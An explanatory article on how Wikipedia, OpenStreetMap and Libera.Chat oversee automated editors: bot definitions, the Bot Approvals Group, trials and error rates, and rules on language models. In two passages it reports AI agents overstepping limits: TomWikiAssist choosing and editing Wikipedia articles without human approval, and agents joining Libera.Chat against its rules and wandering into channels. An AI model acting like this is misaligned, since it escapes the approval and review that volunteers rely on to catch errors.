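# Human oversight of automated editors on Wikipedia and other public platforms

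## How a public wiki is edited and what counts as a bot

A wiki is a website whose readers can change its pages. The best known is Wikipedia, an encyclopedia that volunteers write in some 300 languages. Pew Research Center (2026) counted over 66 million articles in December 2025, about 7 million of them in English. Some of the editing is done by programs, which Wikipedians call bots. On the English edition, the person who runs a bot, called its operator, must normally get other volunteers to approve the task first. The operator is responsible for every edit the bot makes, and an administrator can stop the bot if it goes wrong. Other public platforms, including the database Wikidata, the map OpenStreetMap and some chat networks, have similar rules, but English Wikipedia's are the oldest and best documented.

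### Edits, records and roles

On most Wikipedia pages, anyone can press "edit", change the text and publish the result immediately, usually without prior review. MediaWiki, the software that runs the site, keeps every version of a page and records when it was saved and by which account. Any later editor can compare two versions and undo the newer one, which Wikipedians call a revert. Each edit also appears in a public feed called "recent changes" and on the watchlists of people who follow that page. Uploading a file or creating an account leaves a similar public record, and Wikipedians call all of these logged actions.

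A site can let anyone edit because undoing a bad edit takes a click or two. But this works only if edits arrive slowly enough for people to read them.

Editors settle disagreements by consensus, meaning agreement in open discussion. They discuss each article on its talk page, and they discuss questions that affect the whole site on noticeboards and a forum called the Village Pump. The site's written policies come from the same process.

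Volunteers hold nearly all authority over content and conduct. Around 800 editors of the English edition are administrators, whom other editors choose after a public discussion. Administrators can delete pages, restrict who may edit a page, and block accounts from editing. A smaller group, the bureaucrats, can give an account administrator rights or mark it as a bot. The Bot Approvals Group (BAG), made up of volunteers with programming experience whom the community selects, judges which bots should run. According to *Bots/Dictionary*, a glossary that Wikipedia's editors maintain, bureaucrats formally make the final decision on a bot's status but usually defer to the group.

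The Wikimedia Foundation, a nonprofit in California, hosts Wikipedia but does not choose which bots may edit it. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, an article for the news site The Record, explained that bots may edit when their operators disclose them and community editors approve them. Server load is a partial exception to volunteer control. If a bot causes serious performance problems, Wikipedia's bot policy requires operators to follow the system administrators' directions.

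### What bots do

Roughly 300 accounts on English Wikipedia have the bot flag, a status that lifts some technical limits and hides the account's edits from the default view of recent changes. There are about 2,700 approved bot tasks.

Most of the work bots do is upkeep. ClueBot NG reverts vandalism, which it detects with a neural network trained on past examples. InternetArchiveBot repairs dead links to outside websites, and Citation bot completes and corrects references. By June 2024 these three had made 6.4 million, 5.2 million and 4.9 million edits respectively, according to Wikipedia's list of bots by number of edits (2024). The bot with the most edits, MalnadachBot, had made 11.6 million. These totals include edits outside articles and edits to pages that administrators later deleted. Other bots archive old discussions or deliver notices, and a few, called adminbots, have administrator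 powers and can delete pages or block accounts.

The bot flag exists largely to limit what Wikipedians call flooding. Without it, a bot that updates ten thousand pages would fill the recent changes feed and bury the human edits that volunteers want to check. According to Wikipedia's bot dictionary, the flag reduces this problem but doesn't end it, since the edits still pile up in each page's history. Some bots, such as those that tell users about a discussion, leave their edits unmarked on purpose. The flag also removes a bot's mistakes from the default view of the volunteers who patrol the feed for mistakes, so more depends on what someone checked before the bot got the flag.

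### The definition

Under Wikipedia's bot policy, as it stood in May 2024, bots "generally make automated changes or actions", and once the operator has launched one, people can assume "no further need for human decision-making". The second part of this definition matters more, and it does not depend on speed, volume, the kind of task or the technology. A program that saves one edit a week is a bot if no person decides on that edit. The Bot Approvals Group decides ambiguous cases.

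Wikipedia's bot dictionary, which is not policy, defines a bot more narrowly than the policy does, as an automated tool for repetitive and mundane maintenance. For years the difference hardly mattered, because nearly every bot fitted both definitions. A program that chooses a subject and writes a new article on it fits only the policy's definition.

The policy defines assisted editing as work in which a tool helps with the task and a human makes the decision. AutoWikiBrowser, a popular tool of this kind, can show an editor a series of proposed changes, and the editor approves each one before it goes live. The policy covers such tools as well as bots, but its requirements for assisted editing are much lighter. Someone who plans a large number of assisted edits should first make sure that other editors want them.

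User scripts are harder to classify because the term covers a type of software, regardless of who decides on the edits. A user script is a small program, usually in JavaScript, that changes how Wikipedia's pages look or behave for the person who installs it. Many only rearrange the interface or make common functions easier to reach, and these do not normally need the Bot Approvals Group's approval. Others, such as Twinkle, fill in standard forms and notices for an editor to send, which is assisted editing. A script that saved edits without a person deciding on them would be a bot.

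An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose its own steps, and often its own tasks, towards a goal. The May 2024 policy has no separate category for agents. Using a language model does not in itself make someone's editing automated, and a guideline that editors adopted in March 2026 depends on that distinction. It bars text generated by language models from new and existing articles. Adair (2026) reported in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that people may still ask a model to refine their own writing and use some of its suggestions after human review, provided the model adds no content of its own. A person who works this way is doing assisted editing. A model that picks the article and publishes the change without review is a bot under the policy.

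Wang, Ahamed and Matthews (2026), in *Exploring the Spectrum between Human Editing and Bot Editing with Wikipedia Metadata*, studied tags, the labels on edits that record which tool or process produced them. They classified the tags by who acts (a human, a bot or either) and by how much of the work the software does, then checked the result against the type of account that first used each tag. A large portion of the common tags fell between fully manual and fully automatic. People working tools by hand were the first to use several of the tags classed as bot-only. Some tags in the hybrid class were disproportionately associated with high-volume, heavily automated editing.

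This result is about tags, and Wang and colleagues give no figure for the share of edits that lies in between. They also found that no tag yet marks AI-assisted editing. A related paper, *An analysis of Wikipedia's special tags and their implications* (Ahamed, Wang and colleagues, 2026), puts spell checking at the light end of the range and AI-generated text that a human later edits at the heavy end.

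### Why bots get special treatment

Wikipedia's bot policy gives three reasons for holding bots to a high standard before they run. They can edit far faster than people, each of their edits gets less scrutiny than a human editor would give it, and they may cause severe disruption if they malfunction or someone misuses them.

A bot can repeat a mistake quickly and on many pages while nobody is watching. Wikipedia's bot dictionary gives an example from spelling correction: "Dr. Suess" is usually a misspelling of Dr. Seuss, the children's author, but it can also correctly refer to Dr. Hans Eduard Suess. A person who gets this wrong makes one bad edit, but a bot with the same faulty rule makes the error on every page that mentions Hans Suess, perhaps running on a timer while its operator is asleep. The accepted norm is that a bot should make no more than twenty edits a minute unless it has explicit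 approval to go faster. Even at that rate, it could make 9,600 edits in eight hours. Other editors can revert them all, but somebody first has to find them and separate the bad from the good.

### Hard cases

Assisted editing, in which a person decides on every change, does not meet the definition of a bot. According to the policy, however, editors are more likely to treat it as one if it is faster, produces more edits or involves less human judgment. For example, someone who clicks "accept" 600 times in an hour spends an average of only six seconds on each change. There is no numerical threshold. An editor in doubt should apply for approval, and the Bot Approvals Group then decides whether the case needs the full procedure and a separate account.

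Wikipedians call someone who edits like this a meatbot. Wikipedia's bot dictionary defines a manual bot as a meatbot who works from a dedicated bot account and has approval for the task. This suits corrections like the one to "Dr. Suess", because a human looks at each page and the flag keeps the edits from flooding the feed. The policy requires approval for large-scale article creation, whether by bots or by assisted editing. Editors never agreed on what "large-scale" means, although nobody opposed a suggestion of anything above 25 or 50 pages.

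Some bots edit at the command of people other than their operator. The arrangement that Wikipedia's bot policy prefers relies on OAuth, a method by which a program can act from a user's own account without knowing the password. OAbot, for example, asks users for this access and then edits as them, so the edit goes into the history of the person who wanted it. Sometimes that is not practical, for instance because the action requires special privileges. The bot may then make the edit from its own account, on these conditions:

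- The public record must identify the Wikipedia user who gave the command, typically through a link in the edit summary, the short note that goes with each edit.
- The bot must verify that user's identity by a method that is hard to fake or bypass, such as a wiki login or a non-trivial password. Sensitive actions may require something stronger.
- Everyone who directs the bot must have the skill and knowledge to keep its actions within consensus.

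Disclosing who requested an edit would be of little use without verification, since a stranger could have the bot edit in someone else's name. These edits resemble assisted editing because a human requests each one, but the operator remains responsible for everything the bot's account does, including what other people tell it to do.

A program that edits only its operator's user pages is a bot under the definition but does not need approval. Every account can have user pages for drafts, notes and tests, and the policy exempts automated editing there as long as it is not otherwise disruptive. This fits the reasons for the rules, because a fault in someone's own drafts does not damage anyone else's work. As worded, the exemption would also cover an AI agent that edited only its operator's user pages.

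### The rule on bot-like editing

The policy has a rule against "high-speed or large-scale edits" that go against consensus or contain errors that an attentive human would not make. In a dispute over such edits, it does not matter whether a bot, a human with a script, or a human with no software made them, so editors cannot defend themselves by saying they are not bots. They must stop, and may be blocked if they carry on. Speed alone is not an offence, particularly over a short time.

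The main advantage of judging accounts by their edits is that administrators do not have to prove what is behind an account, which in many cases they could not do. Editors debated this on Wikipedia's bot policy talk page in December 2020 (*Bot policy/Archive 29*, 2020), after someone altered Huggle, a tool for reverting vandalism quickly. Huggle normally requires a permission called rollback, but the altered copy skipped that check. One participant reported that the user had been blocked indefinitely for three reverts, all of them correct. Several experienced editors argued that the tool should not matter, because existing rules against disruption already cover harmful edits and there is no reason to punish harmless ones. An editor named SD0001 added that nobody could enforce a ban on modified versions, since anyone who modifies a tool can also change the tags and summaries it leaves behind.

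The editor Mz7 disagreed because a rule about results takes effect only after something has gone wrong. With a fast tool, that can leave volunteers to check "hundreds upon hundreds of edits" from a short period. Mz7 conceded that people can disguise their tools, but pointed out that Wikipedia also prohibits blocked users from returning under new names, even though they can do so undetected. This seems right as far as it goes, since a rule that is hard to enforce still tells honest people what to do and lets administrators act on the cases they catch. The bot policy effectively combines both approaches. It requires advance approval for anything that meets the definition of a bot, and applies the rule on bot-like editing to whatever that requirement misses.

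An AI agent that edits at a human pace is a hard case for these rules. The best-known example is TomWikiAssist, which edited Wikipedia in March 2026. Gizmodo, citing the agent's blog, reported that the agent had been told to edit Wikipedia but chose the articles itself and made changes without human approval. Under the definition, such an agent is a bot from its first edit, however slowly it works, and any administrator may block it for running without bot approval.

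The rule on bot-like editing is a worse fit. *TomWikiAssist*, a post that month on The Wikipedian, a blog about Wikipedia, described a Village Pump thread where editors were already debating AI agents. Some held that the rule covers agents whatever the technology. Others replied that an agent can easily imitate a person's speed and volume. The wording supports the second group's point, since it covers only fast or large-scale editing. Strictly, editors do not need the rule here, because the definition already covers the agent. But to apply the definition, they have to know that no human is deciding on the edits, and the rule was useful because it let them avoid that question.

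Some operators dispute that bot rules apply to AI agents. The minutes of Libera.Chat's *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026) record that people kept deploying AI agents on the chat network although its policies forbid them. Several had sent emails suggesting that they thought their software was exempt. Libera.Chat's policy leaves less room for that argument than Wikipedia's definition of a bot does. Its staff assume that a language model may spuriously take any action that the software around it permits, so an operator cannot get an exemption by promising that the agent will behave.

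## How bot-approval rules arose and spread

Bots edited Wikipedia before it had any rules for them. Editors added the rules piecemeal, often after a bot had caused trouble or when bots were put to a new kind of work. Other platforms had similar problems but did not all solve them the same way.

### The first imports

Wikipedia's earliest bots copied text from older reference works when the encyclopedia was still mostly empty. According to *History of Wikipedia bots*, a page that Wikipedia's editors maintain and describe as incomplete, contributors imported several hundred entries in February 2002 from Federal Standard 1037C, a glossary of telecommunications terms. They left out short entries, text that was not in the public domain, and entries whose titles Wikipedia already had.

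Imports from Easton's Bible Dictionary, which was about a hundred years old, went less smoothly. One contributor uploaded 125 entries, and two more batches on 7 August 2002 added another 182. Editors objected that the articles were biased and outdated, that the prose was pedantic and Victorian, and that some articles linked to themselves. They worked out the problems with the bot's creator on a mailing list and talk pages, and revised the guidelines for new contributors. The same bot later imported articles from the 1911 Encyclopaedia Britannica.

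This informal approach worked because there were only a few hundred articles to argue about and the bot's creator joined the discussion. But several of these bots ran without an account, so the page histories showed only an IP address. Under Wikipedia's current bot policy, someone who edits without an account must register one before running a bot. The stated reason is that other editors need to be able to reach the operator.

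### Rambot and the first bot policy

An editor called Ram-Man operated Rambot, a bot that created about 30,000 articles on US cities and towns between 18 and 26 October 2002, averaging more than two a minute around the clock. According to reframe[Tech], a German project on algorithms and society, the bot took facts such as location and population from US government data and put them into a template. When English Wikipedia passed 100,000 articles the following January, Rambot had started roughly three in ten of them.

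An error in the source data corrupted around 2,000 of the new articles, about one in fifteen. The flood of new pages also made the recent changes feed hard to use for a time. Wikipedia's history of bots links the first bot policy to the feed problem, not the data error. That makes some sense, because editors could repair the bad articles, however tediously, but while the feed was unusable they could not properly check anyone's edits, including those unrelated to Rambot. The bot flag deals with the feed problem directly.

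The policy did not ban bots like Rambot, which started most of the English articles on US towns, cities and counties. People have been expanding those articles ever since. Another bot, written in 2003, uploaded about 5,000 maps for the county articles. At about the same time as Rambot, a smaller bot created some 800 short articles on Dutch and Swedish municipalities. The practice spread to the Italian edition in 2004, when Gacbot uploaded articles on municipalities in Italy, Poland, Botswana and several other countries.

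### The approvals group

The Bot Approvals Group, which has existed in some form since 2004, applies the bot policy to each new bot. Other editors still decide whether they want a task done, and the group judges whether the particular program will do it properly.

Bot editing grew quickly. Research from 2005 and 2006 had found that bots made at most 2 to 4% of Wikipedia's edits, so many scholars left them out of their data. In *The Lives of Bots*, Geiger (2011) put the figure for the English edition at about 16% and found that 17 of the 20 accounts with the most edits were bots. In other large editions, the share ranged from around 10% in Japanese to 30% in French. These percentages are a poor measure of how much of the text bots wrote, since repairing a link and creating a page each count as one edit, but they show how much activity an approvals body was responsible for by the end of the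 decade.

Bots also appeared where nobody had planned for them. In November 2006, AntiVandalBot, a program that reverted vandalism, was a candidate for the Arbitration Committee, the panel that settles disputes other editors cannot resolve. Its operator, an administrator called Tawker, wrote its candidate statement and joked that it had become self-aware. When another editor removed the statement, Tawker had the bot revert the removal as vandalism. A second editor then removed the statement again, and Tawker restored it from a personal account.

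It was a prank but also a real misuse, because the operator had targeted someone who disagreed with them, using a tool meant to protect articles. Current policy rules this out by limiting a bot account to the edits its designated tasks require. The operator should not use the account even to answer messages about the bot. Geiger dates a more general settlement to the dispute that followed in December over HagermanBot, which signed other people's comments and was eventually given an opt-out.

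### Bots with administrator powers

By this time bots did much of the policing of the site. Geiger reported that on the page where editors ask administrators to act against vandals, bots made about half of all edits and people with semi-automated tools made another 30%. One program, 3RRBot, found and reported editors who had broken the limit of three reverts to a page in 24 hours. An administrator still had to read the report and decide whether to block anyone.

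An adminbot can remove that last step by blocking the account itself. In the late 2000s English Wikipedia brought such bots into its ordinary approval process, with extra conditions.

Most importantly, an adminbot's operator must already be an administrator. Otherwise, someone whom editors had never trusted with an administrator's powers could gain them by writing a program. Before applying, the operator must also show that editors want the bot, through a discussion in a prominent place such as the Village Pump. An application that lacks this support goes on hold or fails. For most bots, bureaucrats follow the approvals group's decision, but the bureaucrat who grants an adminbot its rights is expected to check that enough people knew about the discussion and agreed.

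A bot that deletes pages is hard to test because showing that it works requires deleting some. The policy lets the operator either run the bot "dry", without administrator rights, so that it goes through the steps but cannot carry them out, or run it from a personal administrator account and clearly mark its actions. The policy recommends but does not require publishing an adminbot's source code. An operator who keeps the code private must show it to any administrator or member of the approvals group who asks.

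### Mass page creation

The rules that followed Rambot did not settle whether bots should write articles. According to Wikipedia's essay on bot-created articles, supporters point out that a bot can produce large numbers of correctly formatted pages without constant oversight. In 2008, ClueBot II created about 15,000 short articles on asteroids from a NASA database.

Bots made most of the later changes to those articles. One changed their tags, another linked them to the Japanese edition, and a third corrected a point of style. Eventually a person noticed that the articles amounted to an outdated and broken copy of NASA's website. A large share of them also turned out to fail Wikipedia's notability standard, which requires a subject to have enough outside coverage to deserve its own page. Editors undid the creation in 2012, and the asteroids now share a list of minor planets.

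Better testing would probably not have prevented this. ClueBot II seems to have done what its operator intended, and a trial of fifty asteroid articles would have produced fifty tidy pages. But nobody wanted to maintain 15,000 of them. Whether to take on that work is a question for editors in general, and checking the code cannot answer it.

Wikipedia's policy on mass creation requires approval for creating pages on a large scale, and strongly encourages anyone planning to do so to consult the Village Pump and the groups of editors who look after the subject. The approvals group can make this consultation compulsory. The rule originally covered only articles, but editors later extended it to nearly everything a reader is likely to see, including most categories, portals and files hosted on Wikipedia. The policy also suggests slower methods, such as creating pages in small batches, or drafting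 them outside the encyclopedia so that people can review each one before moving it in. These methods still need approval, but other editors may find them easier to support.

Editors tightened the rule in 2022, after a long discussion under the Arbitration Committee. Most mass-created articles must now cite at least one source that would plausibly help to show notability, meaning an independent, reliable, secondary source with significant coverage of the subject. An entry in a NASA database would not qualify, so ClueBot II's articles would fail unless its operator found a qualifying source for each asteroid. The rule exempts articles that do not have to meet the general notability guideline. Wikipedia usually presumes that legally recognised, inhabited places are notable, so Rambot's town articles might well pass today.

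The three editors who closed Wikipedia's 2022 request for comment on article creation at scale wrote in their closing statement that most of the other proposals failed. One option needed a run-off before they could declare a clear consensus for it, and the numbers were closer among people who had taken part from the start. Participants almost unanimously rejected defining "article creation at scale". A second attempt, a three-part definition, also failed, and the closers called most of the votes for it "wishy-washy".

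One reason to leave the term vague is that people could evade a fixed limit. If the limit were 50 articles, someone could create 49, stop, and come back the next week. But vagueness also means that honest editors can't tell in advance whether a batch of 40 articles needs approval, and much depends on the judgment of whoever objects first. Other editions have set quite different limits. On Swedish Wikipedia, Lsjbot had written about half of all articles by 2013.

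### Smaller wikis and global bots

Many bots had tasks that involved several wikis at once. In the summer of 2003 Rob Hooft developed a bot on the Dutch edition, and its main job became maintaining interlanguage links, which connect an article to its counterparts in other languages. It was working on the Danish edition by August, reached the English edition in October, and was working on the French edition by November. On the English edition it was called Robbot and helped fix links that led to ambiguous titles.

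Maintaining interlanguage links suited bots because each version of an article had to list all the others. An article in *n* languages needed *n*(*n* − 1) links, or 380 for 20 languages. Adding a version in a 21st language meant editing all 20 existing pages, each on a different wiki. If every wiki had run its own approval process, the operator of such a bot would have had to submit the same application dozens of times, often to communities with only a handful of active editors and nobody able to judge the code.

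The Wikimedia communities answered this with a standard bot policy that a wiki can adopt instead of writing its own rules. They keep it on Meta-Wiki, their site for coordinating between projects. The policy allows automatic approval for a few routine jobs, mainly updating interlanguage links and fixing double redirects (redirects that lead to another redirect). After a short run of test edits, the operator of such a bot can get bot status without a local discussion. A single discussion on Meta-Wiki can also approve a global bot, which then has bot status on all the wikis that accept global bots.

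This saves small communities a lot of work, but it means the people who approve a bot may not read the language it edits in. That is tolerable for links and redirects, where mistakes are usually easy to recognise and do not depend on an article's wording. It would be much harder to justify for a bot that corrected grammar.

English Wikipedia, which has plenty of its own reviewers, allows global bots only if they meet its local requirements. It has also needed them less since 2013, because Wikidata, the shared database, now holds one central list of interlanguage links for each subject. English Wikipedia's policy directs interlanguage bots to add links there whenever possible, under Wikidata's own bot policy.

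### OpenStreetMap

OpenStreetMap, a world map that volunteers edit, has a code of conduct for automated edits but no equivalent of the Bot Approvals Group. Anyone planning an automated edit must document it publicly and discuss it beforehand with the mappers whose area it affects. Other mappers may revert edits that skipped these steps. The code covers scripts that run by themselves and also people who run a bulk search-and-replace without checking each object.

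Local knowledge matters more for a map than for most of an encyclopedia. A program may flag a street name as misspelled when the sign on the corner really is spelled that way, and someone who lives nearby is more likely to know this than a programmer in another country. So it is reasonable to ask local mappers rather than a central committee. But this leaves no one in particular with the duty to read the code or supervise a trial, and a quiet local forum may not reply at all.

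### Libera.Chat

On Libera.Chat, a text chat network that many open-source software projects use, a bot must not join a channel, or chat room, without permission from the operators who run it. Asking first makes sense because people in a chat will already have read an unwanted message, whereas a wiki can undo a bot's bad edits later.

This rule is harder to apply to AI agents because they may decide halfway through a task to join another channel that looks useful. An ordinary chat bot joins the channels its operator lists in a settings file, so the operator can ask permission for each. At Libera.Chat's general meeting in July 2026, participants reaffirmed that agent software should be banned if it can even theoretically "wander". Under existing policy, staff may also ban a program that tends to break the rules when set up badly, without waiting for each copy to do so.

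Participants at the meeting considered naming the offending programs, such as OpenClaw and Hermes, in the policy but decided against it. The policy had deliberately left out examples because they believed that agents and their operators tend to read such a list, fail to find their own software and conclude that they are exempt. The emails operators had already sent make this worry plausible, and it applies to any rule that tries to keep up with new software by listing it.

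Participants agreed to merge an update to the network's FAQ after a round of review, and to return to the policy itself in January 2027. They also put off until then a question about "bot mode", a feature Libera.Chat expects to introduce that labels every message a bot sends. Participants quickly leaned towards requiring it for bots that send text from language models, but could not settle whether to require it of all bots. Some thought a recommendation would be unenforceable, and nobody much liked the idea of a requirement that staff deliberately enforced only weakly.

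### Language models on English Wikipedia

English Wikipedia has so far responded to language models mostly with rules about content. In August 2025 its editors made some AI-generated pages eligible for speedy deletion, which lets an administrator remove a page without the usual week of discussion. Under a guideline that followed on 24 November 2025, editors should not use language models "to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The guideline did not cover using a model to rewrite an existing article or add a section to one.

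Editors closed that gap on 20 March 2026 with a rule that "the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article content is prohibited", apart from stated exceptions, as quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. The rule's stated reason is that such text often violates several of Wikipedia's core content policies. An editor quoted in the same report said that administrators were receiving a growing number of complaints about language models and that colleagues were "being overwhelmed".

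There are two exceptions, and both require a person who can judge what the model produced. Editors may use a model for basic copyediting of their own writing, under the conditions Adair reported. They may also use one to translate articles into English from other languages, but only if they know the original language well enough to check the result, according to Quartz's *Wikipedia editors ban AI-generated articles*. Quartz also reported a caution that reviewers should not act on writing style alone, because some people naturally write like a language model. Reviewers should look at the editor's record and at whether the text meets Wikipedia's content rules.

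Some press reports give the vote as 40 to 2 and others as 44 to 2. Adair's description of a discussion among more than 40 editors is consistent with either. The difference did not affect the outcome, since Wikipedia does not decide by counting votes alone and only two editors were opposed. Whether enough editors took part is more open to question. In *Again and Again*, a report for Wikipedia's community newspaper The Signpost, Czarking0, Mitchsavl and Barkeep49 (2026) called a discussion with 89 participants "a relatively local consensus" for a change to the Main Page. About half as many people took part in deciding how the whole encyclopedia may use language models.

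David Lovett, a veteran editor, told Adair that the guideline was not strict enough. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed it, had AI agents in mind as well as people, and said that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day" and cause disruption on a much larger scale than a human editor, even one with a model's help. Editors were writing the guideline in the same month that TomWikiAssist appeared.

Even so, the guideline applies to text, regardless of who or what adds it. A person who pastes in a paragraph from a chatbot breaks it without running a bot. An agent that only sorted articles into categories would add no prose, so it could comply with the guideline and still be an unapproved bot. The bot policy is also stricter, because it prohibits unapproved bots outright. According to Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models, the November version was a content guideline,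 which editors "should generally follow", though exceptions may apply.

Editors continued to change the content rules over the summer, and by late August 2026 they had expanded the speedy deletion criteria to cover "unambiguously LLM-generated pages" and added more technical signs for recognising them. Levivich, the editor who closed the discussion of these changes, noted that it had left unclear how to treat LLM-written code, such as templates and scripts.

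The bot policy seems unchanged. No amendment naming AI agents had been publicly reported by early December 2026, so an agent's operator still has to apply for approval like any other bot operator.

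## Approval before a bot may run

An operator who wants to run a bot on English Wikipedia files a public request for approval, and anyone can comment on it. A member of the Bot Approvals Group usually allows a short trial, and the group then approves or declines the task. The procedure comes from Wikipedia's bot policy, which in May 2024 required approval for every task in which a bot makes logged actions.

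### The application

The operator fills out a short form, describing the task and stating whether the bot will run by itself or under supervision, how often, and on roughly how many pages. The form also has fields for the source code, links to any discussion in which other editors asked for the task, and whether pages can opt out.

*Bots/Requests for approval/ButlerBlogBot 2* (2023) is an ordinary example. An editor called Butlerblog wanted a bot to correct date formats in articles about television programmes, on 20 to 30 pages a day. Butlerblog had been making these corrections with AutoWikiBrowser for about a year, clicking "save" for each edit, and wanted the bot to save them automatically. One other editor commented, in favour. On 24 October, the approvals group allowed a trial of 50 edits. Butlerblog reported two weeks later that the trial was complete, and the group approved the task.

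The policy expects applicants to be editors in good standing who have experience with the kind of work the bot will do. Wikipedia's *Not ready to be a bot operator*, a page for people whose requests have failed early, explains that there is no fixed minimum, but that editors look for some familiarity with how Wikipedia works and expect more of bot operators than of people in other roles.

### The six requirements

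Under Wikipedia's bot policy, the operator should demonstrate six things about the bot:

- It is harmless. Nobody can prove this in advance, so reviewers rely on the trial and, where they can see it, the code.
- It is useful. A bot should not normally make edits that change only a page's underlying code and nothing a reader or editor would notice, because people still have to spend time reviewing them.
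- It does not use resources unnecessarily. For example, a bot that needs much of Wikipedia's text must download a copy of the database instead of requesting pages one by one.
- It performs only tasks for which there is consensus. This is often the hardest requirement to meet.
- It follows Wikipedia's other policies and guidelines.
- It leaves clear and informative edit summaries and messages.

Many bots meet the third requirement with a setting called maxlag, which makes a program wait when the servers are busy. The editor Franamax explained on Wikipedia's bot policy talk page (*Bot policy/Archive 23*, 2008) that such a program tries again every five seconds. It could often wait 40 seconds for a page, then work as fast as the servers allowed once the load fell.

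The fifth requirement rules out some tasks that seem well suited to a bot. An unsupervised bot may not normally correct spelling or grammar, because its operator cannot foresee every case like that of Dr. Suess. It may do so if the operator can show that there will be no false positives, for instance by working from a complete list of the changes, or if editors agree to accept a certain rate of them, as they have for bots that revert vandalism. A bot also should not decide which categories a person belongs in.

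### Who decides what

The approvals group judges the request, a bureaucrat sets the bot flag, and administrators can block the account. The group has no authority over how operators behave. If an operator is rude or ignores complaints, other editors have to use the ordinary dispute channels.

Most requests stay open for a while so that people can ask questions and comment on the trial. The group can skip the trial if a task is simple and uncontroversial or copies an existing one, especially if the group trusts the operator. It can also quickly decline a request if the task is controversial or of a kind it often turns down. Some requests end without a ruling because the operator withdraws or stops replying.

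The flag now has an effect outside the wiki that grants it. According to Wikipedia's *Tech news*, a newsletter about software changes, the Wikimedia projects created a global group in early 2026 for accounts that at least one wiki has approved as bots. Members get no new editing permissions, but approval by even one small wiki can exempt a program from the rate limits meant for abusive web scrapers (programs that copy pages in bulk).

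### A request covering 650,000 articles

*Full date unlinking bot* (2009), one of Wikipedia's bot requests for approval, shows how much work a large request can involve. Many articles contained links on full dates, such as 1 January 2009, which the software had used to display dates in each reader's preferred format. After a long dispute, editors agreed to remove most of these links, and in August 2009 an editor called Harej applied to do it by bot. Another editor scanned a copy of the database and found more than 650,000 articles containing such dates. At six or seven edits a minute, the bot would have to run without interruption for over two months.

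A programmer called Anomie had already read the code line by line. Anomie declined to take any position on whether editors wanted the task, and checked only whether the program would do what its specification described. It would not have. Anomie listed some two dozen points, including these:

- One search pattern had unbalanced parentheses and would not run at all.
- Another was meant to restrict the bot to articles, but would have let it edit many other kinds of page.
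- The program did not check whether it had successfully fetched a page before saving its own version, which could "easily lead to the bot blanking pages".
- It would have mishandled unusual dates such as 30 February 2009, which the existing software handled correctly.
- Its edit summaries consisted of codes that would mean nothing to someone who saw them on a watchlist.

Anomie concluded that the code needed a lot of work before even a test run. Harej and another editor, Tcncv, rewrote much of it over the following days. Anomie calculated that an early version, which paused for 20 seconds after every 15 edits, could make 45 edits a minute on a fast computer. Harej changed the bot to pause for 10 seconds after every edit.

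The bot made 51 edits in its first trial, which ended on 2 October. One was a mistake: it edited the article on August, which it should have skipped. Harej corrected the pattern responsible and asked for 500 more edits. Jarry1250, who handled the request for the approvals group, allowed 200. The bot made 202 edits in this second trial, and three were bad. Two of those blanked the whole page, a problem Anomie had warned about in August. Harej undid the damage and added a check that the page was not empty.

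A third trial of 500 edits finished on 5 November. Two days later, an editor, Ohconfucius, reported no problems so far and promised to keep looking over the next few days. Jarry1250 approved the bot that afternoon, 11 weeks after the application. By then, the Arbitration Committee had passed a motion that the request had been waiting for. Jarry1250 warned that approval was not "carte blanche" and that Harej would still have to monitor the bot, respond to criticism and fix mistakes.

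### What a trial can show

A trial is better at catching common mistakes than rare ones. If a bot gets a proportion *p* of its edits wrong, and each edit is independent of the others, the chance that *n* trial edits are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 50 edits, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 5.8%. So at 95% confidence, a perfect trial of 50 edits rules out only error rates above about 5.8%. A bot with that error rate would make about 5,800 bad edits in a run of 100,000.

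This is an upper limit, and most bots that pass a trial probably have much lower error rates. But the limit falls slowly as the trial gets longer, since it is roughly three divided by the number of error-free edits.

| Clean edits in the trial | Highest error rate the trial does not rule out | Bad edits in 100,000 at that rate | Chance of seeing any error if 1 edit in 1,000 is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
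| 50 | 5.8% | 5,800 | 5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3,000 | 10% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 22% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 600 | 39% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 95% |

To rule out an error rate above 0.1%, volunteers have to check about 3,000 edits and find no errors. At half a minute per edit, that is 25 hours of work for one approval request.

If the date bot had kept blanking pages as often as it did in its second trial, it would have emptied some 6,400 articles. The third trial was much more reassuring, but 500 clean edits are still consistent with an error rate as high as 0.6%, or about 3,900 bad edits over the whole run. That figure assumes all 500 edits had been checked, and Ohconfucius was still checking them. The two earlier trials add little evidence because Harej had since changed the code.

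ButlerBlogBot had a trial of only 50 edits, but it needed much less testing. At 20 to 30 pages a day, an error rate of 5.8% would mean one or two bad edits daily, which people who watch those articles would probably notice within a week or so. Butlerblog, the operator, had also tested the same search patterns by hand for a year. If the volume was similar, that comes to at least 7,000 edits, far more than any trial, although reviewers mostly had to trust the operator's account of how well those edits had gone. A fixed trial length would therefore make little sense, and it seems better to base the length on how many pages a bot could damage before anyone noticed.

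The calculation also assumes that later edits resemble those in the trial, which is often false. Because a bot follows rules, it will get every page of a certain kind wrong and the rest right, and the trial cannot expose errors on kinds of page that it did not include. The date bot's request for approval listed pages from the first trial in ascending order of identification number, from 1004 to 865117. MediaWiki numbers pages roughly in the order people create them, so the trial probably covered only older articles. If newer articles used different templates, the trial would have missed any problem with those. Choosing trial pages at random from the whole list would help and would take almost no extra effort.

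Reading a bot's code can reveal faults that a trial would almost certainly miss. Few articles are likely to mention 30 February, so a trial might run for thousands of edits without reaching one, but Anomie could see the problem in the code. Code review does not always prevent damage, however. Anomie pointed out that a missing check could lead the bot to blank pages, and it still blanked two.

### One approval for each task

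Approval covers a specific task, and neither the operator nor the bot can use it for other work. Wikipedia's bot policy gives the example of a bot that archives old discussions for one group of editors. Its operator can change the age at which discussions are archived without asking again, but should normally file a new request before archiving another group's discussions, though that request might be approved quickly. Likewise, a bot approved to remove deleted categories from articles needs a new approval to remove deleted files. Small repairs to the program do not need a new approval.

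Headbomb, an editor whom the policy quotes, compares approval to a driving licence. People who drive without a licence can get into trouble even if they drive well, and a licence does not entitle anyone to speed. The comparison is helpful, but approval is narrower than a licence. A driving licence covers a person on any road, whereas a bot's approval covers only particular tasks.

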